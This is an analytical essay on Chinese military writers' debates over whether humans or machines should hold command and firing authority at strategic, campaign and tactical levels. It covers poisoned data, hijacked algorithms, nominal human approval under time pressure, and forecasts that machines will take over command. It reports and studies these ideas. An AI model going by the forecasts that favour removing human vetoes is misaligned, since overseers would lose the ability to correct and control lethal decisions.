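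On 25 April 2019, one week after the scheme appeared, *PLA Daily* printed an article by Zeng Zilin and Zou Li on the algorithmic pitfalls of intelligentized operations. Iida cites it among several articles that pointed out that algorithms based on fixed assumptions have trouble responding flexibly to the unexpected, and that uncertain or deceptive information can lead them to misjudge. Both weaknesses are reasons to keep humans in command in complex environments. They also make it risky to rely on the machine to alert a human when it needs help, since it may not detect a successful deception.

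The exceptions could also cover most of the fighting. A campaign over a busy coast might involve civilian ships and airliners, jamming and several neutral countries. A cautious commander could call almost every engagement there complex or politically sensitive, leaving machines very little to command, while another might apply the exceptions only to a few unusual missions. The machines' authority therefore depends heavily on who interprets these phrases, and Iida's summary does not specify who that is. It is also hard to list which engagements are politically sensitive, because even a small one can affect the course of the whole war.

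### Where other writers draw the campaign-level line

In 2018, Li Fenglei and three co-authors described a simpler division in the Chinese journal *Unmanned Systems Technology*. They worked for a research institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned arms manufacturer. According to Iida's summary, they forecast that unmanned systems would replace soldiers and traditional equipment as the main fighting force. Humans would move from the front to the rear, where they would decide strategy and command campaigns, while machines at the front carried out most of the tactical action.

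Iida's English text uses the term "machine-led warfare" for this, which could suggest that machines command. The term in the Japanese text, 機械主戦, is closer to "machines as the main fighters". Li Fenglei and colleagues were describing who fights, and they did not clearly give machines the right to choose what to attack. In the Japanese summary, the network that links the machines lets people in the rear control them and helps the machines coordinate with one another. A person could therefore still authorise each attack remotely. Yuan and colleagues went further by proposing to give machines the authority to command.

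At the campaign level, Li Fenglei and colleagues were the more restrictive, leaving command entirely to humans. In the air-defence example, the general would divide the launchers, although software could still offer advice.

Wei Dong and Gao Kai reached a similar result in June 2019 by listing tasks. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, Wei and Gao made humans responsible for deploying forces, choosing targets, assigning missions and defining success. AI-enabled weapons would then conduct reconnaissance, strike and assess the damage on their own. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, would have let machines share in choosing targets and assigning tasks. Wei and Gao's division is easier to apply to a planned strike than to air defence, where nobody can list the incoming missiles beforehand and a human could at most define the kinds of object the battery may shoot at.

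Wang and Zuo, writing in *PLA Daily* in June 2020, also left planning to humans. They wrote that people would make weapons, plan operations, decide how to use the weapons and devise tactics, but might not fight directly. They therefore left some tactical thinking to humans, as long as it was done before the battle.

In their January 2020 article, Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei gave people the smallest role. People would influence operations through the goals they set and the software and data they supplied, while AI carried out the orders. Read literally, this could leave the whole campaign to machines. The general might tell the software to protect the power station first, and the software would work out how many launchers that required.

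| Writers | Campaign level | Tactical level |
|---|---|---|
| Li Fenglei and colleagues (2018) | Humans command | Machines do most of the fighting; who authorises an attack is unclear |
| Yuan and colleagues (April 2019) | Authority passes to machines in part | Machines command air, missile and network defence, with exceptions |
| Wei and Gao (June 2019) | Humans deploy forces, choose targets and assign missions | Machines scout, strike and assess damage |
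| Fu and colleagues (January 2020) | Possibly machines, within goals that humans set | Machines carry out orders |
| Wang and Zuo (June 2020) | Humans plan operations | Humans devise tactics beforehand but may not take part in the fighting |

The comparison is approximate because only the 2018 and April 2019 articles clearly refer to levels of command, and assigning the other writers' tasks to a level requires some interpretation. The table still shows how much the writers disagreed about campaigns, though they agreed that machines would do much of the fighting.

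The civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong divided the levels differently again in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance", 2020). They argued that AI encourages decentralised, constantly changing networks at both the campaign and tactical levels, but would not upset strategic stability based on nuclear deterrence. They described these effects without recommending who should decide. If they were right about the networks, however, a campaign commander might find it increasingly difficult to keep the central role that Li Fenglei and colleagues expected.

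Iida found some Chinese writers arguing that AI should take part in higher levels of command as it improves, alongside a firmly entrenched view that humans should keep the final say there. Li Minghai held versions of both views. For the near term, Li proposed what the Japanese text calls 人机混合决定 ("human-machine mixed decisions"), in which people make the high-level decisions that require a kind of artistry and machines process the data. In the longer term, Li expected neural networks to make strategic decisions without human involvement. Yuan and colleagues' view that strategy should be reserved for humans was therefore already disputed when they published it.

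Their affiliation may also explain some of their readiness to delegate. In a 2020 article that Iida cites, the Japanese scholar Asano Ryo distinguished between enthusiastic theorists and more reluctant practitioners in the PLA's debate. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science are closer to the theorists, and their scheme does not show that officers in air-defence units wanted to give up the decision to fire.

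### Versions since 2023

Recent Chinese texts contain parts of the 2019 scheme but seldom its full division into three levels. The closest parallel is the 2025 engineering review by Li Zhe and colleagues. Its middle category, managerial decisions that humans and machines deliberate on together, resembles partial authority at the campaign level, although most of the examples are civilian.

Gao Kai and Chen Liang's January 2025 article on precision strike describes a system that would handle campaign and tactical decisions in a single process. In Yuan and colleagues' terms, allocating weapons across a large operation is a campaign task, and giving permission to fire is a tactical one. The article gives machines a larger part in matching weapons to targets than Gao Kai and Wei Dong did in 2019, though the shared name does not prove that this is the same Gao Kai.

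Other *PLA Daily* articles put more emphasis on human authority. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes one, printed on New Year's Eve 2024, that called for AI to remain a tool guided by human judgement. AI could support people in tasks that included planning. Yuan and colleagues had expected some authority over campaign planning to pass to AI, so the 2024 article allows AI less authority over planning than they did.

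That emphasis has become more common in the newspaper. According to counts in War on the Rocks, *PLA Daily* articles on AI and command that explicitly assert the human commander's final authority and responsibility rose about 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose about 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. This does not establish that writers had abandoned the 2019 scheme, because a commander could claim final authority over an air-defence battery after authorising its software to fire on its own.

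The *PLA Daily* article on "flexible command" might allow the boundary between human and machine authority to move. If its "dynamic delegation" covers software as well as subordinate headquarters, a commander could give a battery's software more authority during a mass attack and withdraw it afterwards. Yuan and colleagues' exceptions allow some movement, but only towards human control and only at the tactical level.

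Foreign observers have described a cruder division. Larry Wortzel, an American China specialist, wrote in The Washington Times (2025) that Xi had agreed with President Biden to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, but that PLA writings showed an "aggressive push" towards AI-enabled kill chains and autonomous systems at the operational and tactical levels. The operational level corresponds to the Chinese campaign level, so Wortzel places the main boundary above the campaign level. However, autonomous weapons and fast kill chains do not necessarily give machines the final say over a campaign, which several of the Chinese writers above reserved for humans.

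Wortzel also objected that in a crisis an adversary may misread which decisions humans are making and which have gone to machines, a problem that applies to any graded scheme. If the battery at the port shot down an unarmed surveillance drone, the adversary could take a routine machine decision for a deliberate escalation by the leadership, or dismiss an intended warning as a malfunction. The exception for political sensitivity would help only if the defending commander foresaw how the adversary would interpret the shot. Publishing the rules might reduce the confusion, but it would also show the adversary where the defences fire automatically and which conditions require a slower human decision.

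## The view that humans should decide at every level

Some Chinese writers want humans to make every decision. This would make China's actions easier for an adversary to interpret, but the writers want it for other reasons. The clearest of them published an article in autumn 2019 called 智能化战争不会让人走开 ("Intelligentized warfare will not let people walk away"). According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, the author wanted commanders "at all levels" to decide personally and thought full autonomy for machines would be a "disaster".

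The author's name is probably Xu Li (徐立). Pollpeter and Kerrigan give the name as Li Xu, apparently with the family name last, and date the article 17 October 2019. Iida's English text has Chu Li and 17 September. These differences seem to come from errors in the Japanese original, which prints the surname as 除 (*chu*), hardly ever a surname, instead of the similar-looking and very common 徐 (*xu*). It apparently makes the same mistake with another author. It also dates the article to the "19th month", which someone seems to have corrected to September when October was meant.

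Xu Li's demand, read strictly, rules out the scheme that Yuan Yi and colleagues published six months earlier, in which machines would command air, missile and network defence. But the demand does not specify what counts as a decision. A battery commander who approves each shot is deciding personally, but in a sense a commander who switches the system to automatic when a raid begins is too.

Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces had taken a similar position in *PLA Daily* on 30 April 2019. In Iida's summary, Wang called humans the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare" and placed them at the core of the OODA loop. But Wang was describing the loop as a whole, not each level of command.

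The January 2020 article by Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei is harder to classify. Iida lists it with Wang's and Xu Li's among articles that stress the human role, while Pollpeter and Kerrigan read it as predicting human involvement only at the top. Both readings fit the article, in which people set goals and AI carries out orders. Humans remain indispensable in that arrangement, but lower-level commanders, such as a battery commander, might have no decisions left to make.

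The concern emerged around the same time as the policy. On 29 November 2017, six weeks after Xi's congress report, a Party website published an article by Zhang Fengpo whose title called for military AI to give prominence to the role of people. The Taiwanese scholar 謝游麟 (Xie Youlin) cites the article.

### People decide wars

The oldest argument for this view comes from Marxism. Mao Zedong argued in *On Protracted War* (1938) that people, not things, decide who wins, and a contributor to *PLA Daily* repeated the point on 30 March 2023. The article was about "people's war", in which the Party mobilises the population to defeat its enemies. That is a claim about political support, and it does not imply that a human must approve each missile launch.

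In *PLA Daily* on 4 July 2019, Ma Rongsheng applied the idea to AI, citing Engels's remark that guns do not move by themselves and need brave hearts and strong hands. The remark fits autonomous weapons poorly, since they do move by themselves. Ma accepted that combat between machines would largely replace combat between people, and that autonomous decision-making would reshape operations. But he thought the human role would still be decisive, because people had transferred some of their own functions into the weapons.

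On that account, people decide wars whatever the machines do. If skill built into a weapon counts as human decision, the thesis holds even when no officer is in the loop. A sea mine, for example, contains its designers' skill, but it sinks a ship that nobody chose to attack. Wang Ronghui's argument has the same weakness where it treats big data and deep learning as products of human wisdom. A writer's agreement with Mao is therefore weak evidence of which decisions that writer would leave to a commander.

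Ma's point about fighting spirit is more useful. Conviction, courage and clever tactics can let a weaker force beat a stronger one, so a commander who knows the troops might reasonably hold a position that software, comparing numbers, would abandon. This probably applies best to infantry. Li Jiyong argued in *PLA Daily* on 7 May 2020 that even highly automated warfare ends with people fighting people, and that better technology makes humans' leading role more prominent. The argument is much weaker for an air-defence battery, where the target is a missile and morale hardly affects whether to shoot.

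### War as an art

Pollpeter and Kerrigan also found writers who described war as an art that needs human creativity. Zhang Xuehui gave a historical example in *PLA Daily* in July 2019. In 1950, during the Korean War, Lei Yingfu and other Chinese analysts forecast that American forces under General Douglas MacArthur might land at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front. The Americans landed there that September. Zhang credited the analysts with combining quantitative analysis and a judgement of MacArthur as a risk-taker, and doubted that computer simulation alone could have reached the same conclusion.

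Another of Zhang Xuehui's examples involves work that a computer could do well. Before the PLA attacked the island of Yijiangshan in 1955, General Zhang Aiping had people collect 20 years of marine weather forecasts and consult records from Sakhalin to Indonesia. They found that the weather off eastern Zhejiang was usually good from 16 to 20 January, and the timing of the attack surprised the defenders and their American advisers. Attacking then took human boldness, but they identified the period of good weather by searching for a pattern in a large body of data.

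Famous successes are also weak evidence for human judgement in general, because military writers have less reason to collect staff forecasts that proved wrong. The PLA's list of "five incapables" includes officers who have difficulty judging a situation. A rule that humans decide at every level protects the judgement of mediocre commanders as well as brilliant ones.

A broader version of the argument rests on complexity and uncertainty rather than genius. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) observes that successful commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that war may not provide, and that complexity and uncertainty tend to frustrate ambitious military automation. A delivery company, for example, has fairly stable rules and customers who seldom try to deceive it. A battery crew does face deception, so Lindsay's point applies at the tactical level too. But uncertainty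 varies from task to task, so this is a better argument for keeping humans in charge of uncertain decisions than of all decisions. Whether machines are creative enough for the most difficult decisions would need to be tested.

### Responsibility for killing

Unlike a commander, a computer cannot be court-martialed for ordering an unlawful attack. According to The Star, the *PLA Daily* article of 31 December 2024 listed the inability to take responsibility as one of AI's weaknesses. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had found the same concern about accountability in earlier articles.

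This argument supports the claim that humans should decide at every level more strongly than the others do, because much of the killing in war happens in single engagements, where the graded schemes would give machines the most authority. But it requires only that some person answer for each death, not that the person approve each shot. An army could hold the officer who switched a battery to automatic responsible for everything it hit, as it might hold a commander responsible for laying a minefield. Officers would then have a strong reason to be careful about when they used the automatic mode.

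Requiring human approval for every shot could make accountability worse, because an operator with three seconds to approve a launch would take the blame for something they had almost no control over.

The 2024 article used missile defence as an example. Its author claimed that even advanced autonomous systems of this kind typically rely on human operators for the final decision, to ensure accountability. Yuan and colleagues had chosen missile defence as a task for machine command. The accountability argument is weakest there if the system identifies its targets correctly, because an incoming missile has nobody on board. If the target turns out to be an airliner, however, it becomes urgent to establish who is responsible for the shot.

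Some Chinese writers worried more about the decision to go to war. According to the Japanese text of Iida's paper, Zhao Xiangang and Liu Xiaoxing, among others, warned that unmanned combat could reduce casualties and so make leaders readier to fight. Keeping an officer in every decision loop would not solve that problem, because the officer would be safe in the rear.

### Opaque and fragile algorithms

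A "black box" is a system whose users cannot trace how it gets from its data to its answer. The 2024 article presented a final human decision as protection against the errors this can hide. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei had described other weaknesses of AI systems in a *PLA Daily* article on 7 May 2020. They wrote that having several AI systems on one battlefield makes it more complicated, that conflicts between the systems increase the risk of accidents, and that enemies can be expected to break into each other's systems or feed them poisoned data. Ma Rongsheng added that an enemy might take control of an algorithm and turn it against its owner.

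A human check works best on errors that are visible in the software's recommendation. An officer who knows the city can refuse a recommendation to strike a hospital. But if poisoned data has put a non-existent missile launcher on the map, a plan to destroy it will look sensible to the officer. Errors are even harder to catch when the officer cannot see why the software recommended the plan and can judge only the plan itself.

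Information from outside the system, such as a reconnaissance team's report, may be the better protection. Ma proposed technical remedies: protecting information more strongly and developing "counter-AI technology" alongside AI. Better engineering could weaken this argument for human command over time, though an enemy who keeps adapting will probably still find faults.

### "Humans plan and AI executes"

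According to The Star, the article of 31 December 2024 also expressed a preference for a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". In this model, commanders develop the strategy and tactics, and the technology carries them out with some human oversight. The Star attributes this preference to the PLA itself, but a newspaper article is not enough to establish that the PLA holds it.

The same article also proposed that machines analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions. Here a machine may devise the plan and the commander accepts or rejects it, whereas in the first arrangement the commander devises the plan and a machine carries it out. A headquarters could combine the two by having software draft options, a human choose one and the software execute it. How much the human decided would then depend on how much the software had settled in drafting the options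 and how much the order left it to decide during execution.

A commander who wants to close an enemy airfield might name eight points on the runway and the hour of the attack, leaving the software to work out only the flight paths. Or the commander might order only that the airfield stay closed until Friday. In both cases a human plans and a machine executes, but under the second order the software may have to decide whether to attack repair crews, or whether to strike a fuel convoy that has stopped beside a clinic.

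Decisions about killing arise in both the planning and execution stages of an operation. The formula alone does not guarantee that a human makes them at every level, because it does not require the commander to foresee all such choices or the software to stop for a human decision.

Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a PLA exercise that used the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco. The system sent out drones and used their data to model the battlefield and track targets. It then devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. If an officer approved every strike, a human still made the final decision, but the system had done much of the planning.

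Later *PLA Daily* articles support the principle of human command more clearly than this division. In January 2025, weeks after the formula appeared, the newspaper printed Gao Kai and Chen Liang's proposal for a system that would assign strikes from a changing target list. The article on how command competence can meet the challenge of algorithms divided the work by ability instead of by stage, leaving complex situations to people. That division is closer to Xu Li's position, because a complex situation can arise while a machine is executing a plan.

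### Approval in name only

A commander can have the final say over a plan and still contribute very little to it when time is short. Suppose a machine-made plan rests on 60 assumptions about things like enemy radar, fuel and weather, and the commander needs a minute to check each one. Checking them all takes an hour. A commander with only ten minutes can check ten, and if one assumption is wrong and nothing distinguishes it from the others, the chance of finding it is one in six.

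The pace of combat makes the second case more likely. A *PLA Daily* article of 18 May 2021 estimated that the OODA cycle shrank from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to ten minutes in the 2003 Iraq War.

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned in *PLA Daily* that under this kind of pressure, human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear. They imagined a fully automated battlefield where AI would fix on targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war began, and plan rapid strikes. The enemy would have less time to respond and so a stronger incentive to strike first. If strategic decisions were automated too, a misjudgement could be devastating.

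They also compared the military competition in AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each power adopts immature systems for fear of falling behind. The same reasoning applies to human review. Whatever its rival does, each country has a reason to shorten its reviews, either to gain time or to avoid losing it, although both would be safer if neither did. Both could shorten their reviews while their regulations still required humans to decide.

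Western writers describe a similar shift. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) sees operators moving from in the loop to on the loop in tactical and perhaps even strategic decisions, and then off the loop because they are biologically unable to keep up.

Using AI for slower staff work carries a related risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several courses of action. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian army, accepts that AI can speed up operations and lighten the load on commanders and staff, but warns against relying too heavily on its numbers and outputs. A staff comes to understand its own plan by doing some of the work that AI takes over.

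### Training, review points and competing plans

PLA writers have suggested several practices that could make approval more than a formality, though usually while discussing something else. In an article on the same *PLA Daily* page as Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei's warning, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang argued that war involves too much chance for combat simulations to predict results well. They wanted to train officers to use simulations to explore a problem and find out what drives the outcome. An officer trained this way would be more likely to question a machine's top-ranked plan than to accept its score.

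On 9 February, a contributor to *PLA Daily* (2023) made the related proposal that staff officers should develop from specialists with one skill into all-round advisers who can read maps, gather the information a commander needs, list key targets and make their own proposals. Such officers would have some basis for disagreeing with software, but they would also use digital platforms and databases, so a fault in the shared data could mislead them too. Training may help a commander choose which ten assumptions to check, but it does not extend a ten-minute deadline.

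Another remedy is to set points at which the process stops for human review. Zhou and colleagues' call in 2022 for human judgement "at key moments" is a step towards this, although they did not specify the moments. Hu and Wang were more specific about simulations, in which they wanted computers to calculate routine matters such as movement and energy use, and people to handle command decisions and damage and to intervene more often during the run. They thought simulations had become less effective as computer programs took control of them.

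Their evidence is thin. They point out that the most famous successful war games came before computers, and cite those for Pearl Harbor, Midway and the German Blitzkrieg. Midway is an awkward choice because, in a well-known Japanese account of the game before that battle, the umpire overruled the dice and reduced the hits on Japan's aircraft carriers. Japan then lost four carriers in the real battle. Human intervention can correct a rigid model, but it can also remove results that senior officers dislike.

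Review points also take time, and an enemy will not pause for them as a simulation does. The delay matters little to a general who is moving launchers by road, but it is often too long for the crew of a battery under missile attack.

The planning software that Zhou and colleagues wanted could give a commander several plans to compare, but plans from one system may share the same mistake. Suppose each plan has a one-in-five chance of missing a minefield. If the software makes one plan and a human staff makes another from separate reports, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is one in 25. If the software makes both plans from the same map, and any error comes from that map, the chance stays at one in five, however different the two routes look.

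A battery under attack does not have the people or hours to prepare a second plan, though a campaign headquarters may. The battery's commander can decide beforehand what the system may shoot at, in which airspace and for how long, but the machine would then choose the individual shots. Xu Li would have to count setting those limits as a personal decision by the commander, or accept that some missiles will get through while the commander is still deciding.

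## The view that machines will take over more of command

A few PLA writers also believe that commanders are too slow to keep up with combat, but conclude that machines will have to make more of the decisions and that officers will end up assisting the machines. The main statements of this minority view date from 2019.

Li Minghai took this view furthest. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Howard Wang and John Dotson, 2019) identifies him as a senior colonel and deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response at the National Defense University.

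### Li Minghai's three kinds of decision

In *PLA Daily* on 15 January 2019, Li forecast a shift from "human decisions" to "intelligentized decisions". According to Iida, Li divided intelligentized decisions into human-machine, "cloud brain" and neural-network decisions.

For the near term, Li proposed mixed human-machine decisions, in which people keep the choices that call for artistry. Li divided the work by ability, since people are more creative and flexible and show more initiative, while machines are fast and precise and do not tire. Most defenders of human command could have accepted this proposal.

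Cloud-brain decisions depend on a network that links scattered units, gathers their information and is central to command and control. The network can pool the units' resources, and after a cyberattack it can quickly reorganize itself and continue making decisions. Iida describes the cloud brain as providing "advanced support", which sounds like advice, but the network could also end up in command. If an attack cut off the general who commands the 24 missile launchers in the earlier example, and the network kept moving them, it would hold decision authority for as long as the general was out of contact, unless a deputy elsewhere took over. This could happen even if the army only meant to build a network that survives attack.

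Li expected that if neural-network technology kept advancing, AI would become more self-aware and make strategic decisions with no human involvement. In the air-defence example, the machine would decide whether to fire on the bombers gathering outside the country's airspace, and so whether to start the war.

Li did not explain how to reach the neural network. In China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield* (2019), Brent Eastwood found no concrete steps towards it and thought decision-making by cloud brain might be many decades away. Eastwood also read the neural network as an improvement to the cloud brain, whereas Iida treats it as a separate kind of decision. The last step looks smaller on Eastwood's reading, because the PLA would be putting better software into a network it already used.

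Other Chinese strategists used similar vocabulary but kept a human commander. Writing for NDU Press (2020), the American analyst Elsa Kania said they expected officers to command through brain-machine integration, supported by cloud infrastructure.

### Why AlphaGo counted as evidence

Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that Li cited AlphaGo in predicting that humans would move out of the loop and exchange roles with machines. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and China's top player, Ke Jie, the following year.

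Go mattered because people had thought it depended on intuition. It has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players often cannot explain why a move is good. *从AlphaGo到平行智能* (2016) ("From AlphaGo to parallel intelligence"), an article in a Chinese science journal, quotes Nolan Bushnell, the founder of the games company Atari, who called Go the only game that requires a balance between the two halves of the brain. According to the article, the AlphaGo match had persuaded more people that an age of "intelligent technology" was following the ages of industrial and information technology. The PLA's sequence of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization is almost the same.

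Defence writers took up the subject quickly. Zhu (2017), in *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, opened with Ke Jie's defeat the week before and asked what AI meant for the defence industry.

Li left high-level decisions to people because they required artistry. That reason began to look temporary once AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at Go, a game famous for artistry. The match also illustrated the reversed roles, since AlphaGo chose the moves and a DeepMind engineer placed the stones for it.

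The analogy with Go supports the claim about intuition better than it supports a claim about war, because both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games and learn who won each one. AlphaGo, Li's best evidence, also won without any self-awareness, which counts against Li's assumption that a machine would need more of it to make strategic decisions.

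Li also gave a military example, according to The Washington Times (2019). Li wrote that in late 2015 Russian forces in Syria attacked an Islamic State position with ten unmanned ground vehicles and one drone, killing 70 fighters. Even if this account is accurate, it describes robots fighting at the front, and it is unclear whether they or remote operators chose the targets.

### Servants, partners and replacements

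In their July 2019 *PLA Daily* article, Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao expected unmanned forces to become the main actors in combat. These forces would usually fight alongside crewed units and sometimes carry out missions independently. Zhao and You therefore expected machines to turn from servants into partners, with humans and machines each making up for what the other lacked.

However, a machine described as a "partner" can still take orders. On 20 April 2023, a contributor to *PLA Daily* used the same word for unmanned vehicles and aircraft that keep formation and avoid threats by themselves but carry out tasks assigned by a crewed platform. The contributor called them an extended "arm" of that platform and rated their autonomy as low. Zhao and You's forecast therefore concerns command mainly where they expected machines to work alone. In a mixed formation, the human pilot might treat a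 drone as a partner and still choose every target.

In December 2019, Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen forecast that more advanced AI might end "human-oriented and AI-assisted" command. The forecast depends on AI advancing, so a reader who expected AI to improve little could accept it and still expect humans to stay in charge.

In August 2019 Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice-president of the Academy of Military Science, called for machines to replace humans wherever possible. This sets no fixed limit, so the same principle might cover flying a reconnaissance drone one year and planning a blockade ten years later. But Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite He Lei and Li on the limits of machines, so neither supported automation without reservations.

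### From adviser to commander

Together, these articles imply a sequence in which machines first advise, then decide under human supervision, and finally decide with human support. Each step requires more of both the machines and the people who work with them.

Giving advice requires the least of the software. It needs usable data, and its proposals have to be good enough, and early enough, to be worth reading. The general can ignore its proposal for dividing the launchers, so a poor one wastes little more than the staff's time, provided that someone notices it is poor.

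When the software makes the allocation itself and the general can only stop it, the software has to be right most of the time, because a general who must keep intervening saves no work. The general must also recognise a mistake in time to act, which is difficult with large groups of drones. In a July 2019 *PLA Daily* article on swarms that Iida cites, Chai Shan described platforms that organise themselves, adapt and communicate with one another under a shared algorithm. An officer could call off such a swarm but, like the operator in the 200-drone test, could hardly follow each machine's choices.

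Taking away the veto requires the supervisor to have become a hindrance. A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Supervision improves the results only if

c × (1 − p) > f × p

Here p is the share of the machine's decisions that are right, c is the share of its mistakes that the officer corrects, and f is the share of its right decisions that the officer wrongly overrules. Suppose the officer corrects half of the mistakes and overrules 5 percent of the right decisions. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, then in 1,000 decisions the officer corrects 50 mistakes and overrules 45 right decisions, a small gain. If the machine improves to 99 percent, the same officer corrects 5 mistakes and overrules about 50 right decisions.

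The army would now do better without the officer's veto, even though the officer is no worse than before. Something similar happened in chess, where for some years a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, until the programs became so strong that the human had little to add.

This is probably the best argument for the minority view, and it does not require machines to be self-aware or to beat a commander of genius. But it assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the officer is still worth having if the average mistake he or she corrects would have done more than about ten times as much harm as spoiling the average good decision. In air defence, saving one airliner could outweigh many missed shots. The difference could be much larger in a decision to start a war.

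The calculation also requires someone to know p. An air-defence unit can test its software against thousands of simulated raids, using real radar recordings as well. Nobody can observe 1,000 decisions to go to war, and the PLA has little recent combat experience. According to NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, better simulation could train the PLA's inexperienced forces and supply data for an eventual "command brain". But a machine that learns to command in a simulator may also learn the simulator's mistakes, which its score there would not reveal. The case for removing the human is therefore weakest for strategic decisions, where Li's forecast was boldest.

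Humans who support a machine would still have to set its goals precisely enough for it to follow, supply information that its sensors miss, and take back command if it failed. Taking back command may be the hardest of these, because an officer who has spent ten years assisting software may no longer be able to run a campaign without it.

### Forecasts and recommendations

Someone can expect machines to take over command without wanting them to. Li, Chen and Cong, and Zhao and You mostly made forecasts, while He Lei made a recommendation. In *PLA Daily* in 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned that human supervision might disappear, even from strategic decisions. Their forecast is close in scope to Li's, but they listed the outcome as a danger.

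Zhao Xiangang also had misgivings. Only four months after the forecast of partnership, Zhao and Liu Xiaoxing warned about leaders' readiness to go to war.

Competition makes it harder to distinguish predicting that machines will take over command from recommending it. Li wrote that the side with the better algorithms would predict the battle more accurately and could win before it began. A reader who believes this and wants the PLA to win will conclude that it should build such algorithms, whether or not Li recommended giving them command. The Washington Times presented Li's article as an outline of how the PLA planned to use AI, but one signed article cannot establish what the PLA planned.

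The forecast that machines will take over more of command can also support limiting their role. Xu and Yang described a prisoner's dilemma, which gives both sides a reason to negotiate limits. Someone who shares their fears would welcome an agreement, but anyone who prefers machines, as He Lei does, would want to replace people even if the rival agreed not to.

Slow technical progress, or an army's refusal to delegate, would refute a forecast that machines will take over more of command. A recommendation that they should do so could still be right in either case, but good evidence that machine command produces worse results would refute it.

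### How fast AI would advance

Iida suggests that Chinese writers disagreed about intelligentized war partly because they had different expectations of how fast AI would advance. Those who thought it would replace or surpass human intelligence fairly soon expected a completely new kind of war. Those who thought it would progress gradually and remain an aid to human intelligence expected a continuation of informatized war.

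Iida used this to explain the dispute over the character of war, but it also applies to the dispute over decision authority, because 人主机辅 gives the machine the role of an "auxiliary". A writer who expects AI to remain an auxiliary has no need to ask whether the formula would still hold if AI took on a larger role.

In 2020, Jia and Wang described current AI as essentially a tool for processing data according to explicit rules, and they concluded that war was moving towards informatized war with intelligent units. Li, by contrast, was thinking of self-aware neural networks. Because they had different kinds of AI in mind, the three could have agreed on every principle of command and still disagreed about who would be in command in 2050.

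The expected speed of AI progress explains less of Li's disagreement with Yuan and colleagues, who would have kept strategy for humans even if AI improved rapidly. The two sides disagreed about whether any level of ability would entitle a machine to decide on war. Faster progress did not obviously win Li more support either. In the War on the Rocks counts, assertions of the commander's final authority grew faster than articles on AI in general, even as AI improved greatly. Some writers may have changed their minds without saying so in a Party newspaper.

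### The view since 2022

Zhao Xiangang wrote about unmanned combat again after Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" at the 20th Party congress in October 2022. In *Dominating the Battlefield*, written for the Chinese navy's newspaper and translated by the U.S. Naval War College, Zhao and Su (2024) describe machines that scout, identify targets, decide and attack without control from the rear. They argue that valuable targets appear suddenly and briefly, so an order from the rear may arrive too late.

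However, the machines would act on "operational authority given beforehand", and whoever grants that authority can presumably limit it to one area or one kind of target. The machines would have a great deal of freedom in a single attack, but their authority would be much narrower than in Li's forecast and would fit within the scheme of Yuan and colleagues.

Zhao and Su's examples are weak evidence that machines make decisions. They cite the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, but President Trump ordered that killing and a crew controlled the drone remotely. They also describe a palm-sized attack robot called "Killer Bee" being displayed at a United Nations meeting on weapons in November 2017. The description closely matches *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that campaigners against autonomous weapons screened there. Li's 2019 article describes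 a beetle-sized drone that scans a soldier's face and strikes the head, an example that may have come from the same film.

Zhang Long, whose article appeared in the same naval series as Zhao and Su's, adopted part of the minority view. Zhang expected weapon systems with weak centres, or none, to completely change the human-centred model of control and decision-making. But Zhang also warned readers against both contempt for military AI and the belief that it is all-powerful, and insisted that war would still serve politics and that soldiers and the people would still decide its outcome. A navy officer could conclude from the article either that machines will make most of the decisions in a battle or that nothing essential about command will change.

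It is not clear whether Li, He Lei, Chen or Cong have changed their minds since large language models appeared. Takagi's 2023 survey shows that other writers continued to publish the idea.

According to NBR, PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command as the next major development after unmanned systems but still consider it a long way off. The PLA has gone further in war-gaming. Writing in a Taiwanese naval journal, 張志威 (Zhang Zhiwei, 2026) describes PLA war-gaming programs such as "Prophet" (先知) as AI decision systems that drastically shorten the OODA loop.

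## Whether combat leaves time for a human decision

Writers who would give machines authority in combat mostly argue that people are too slow. In *PLA Daily* on 18 May 2021, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu supported that argument with estimates of how long the OODA cycle took in five wars.

### The length of the loop in five wars

| War | Length of the OODA cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
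| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time, for drones that both find and strike targets |

Li Shihua and colleagues concluded that war was gradually entering an age of "instant kills" (秒杀). By their figures, the cycle became 432 times shorter between 1991 and 2003, but they give no source and do not define where the cycle starts and ends. The figures probably describe different activities.

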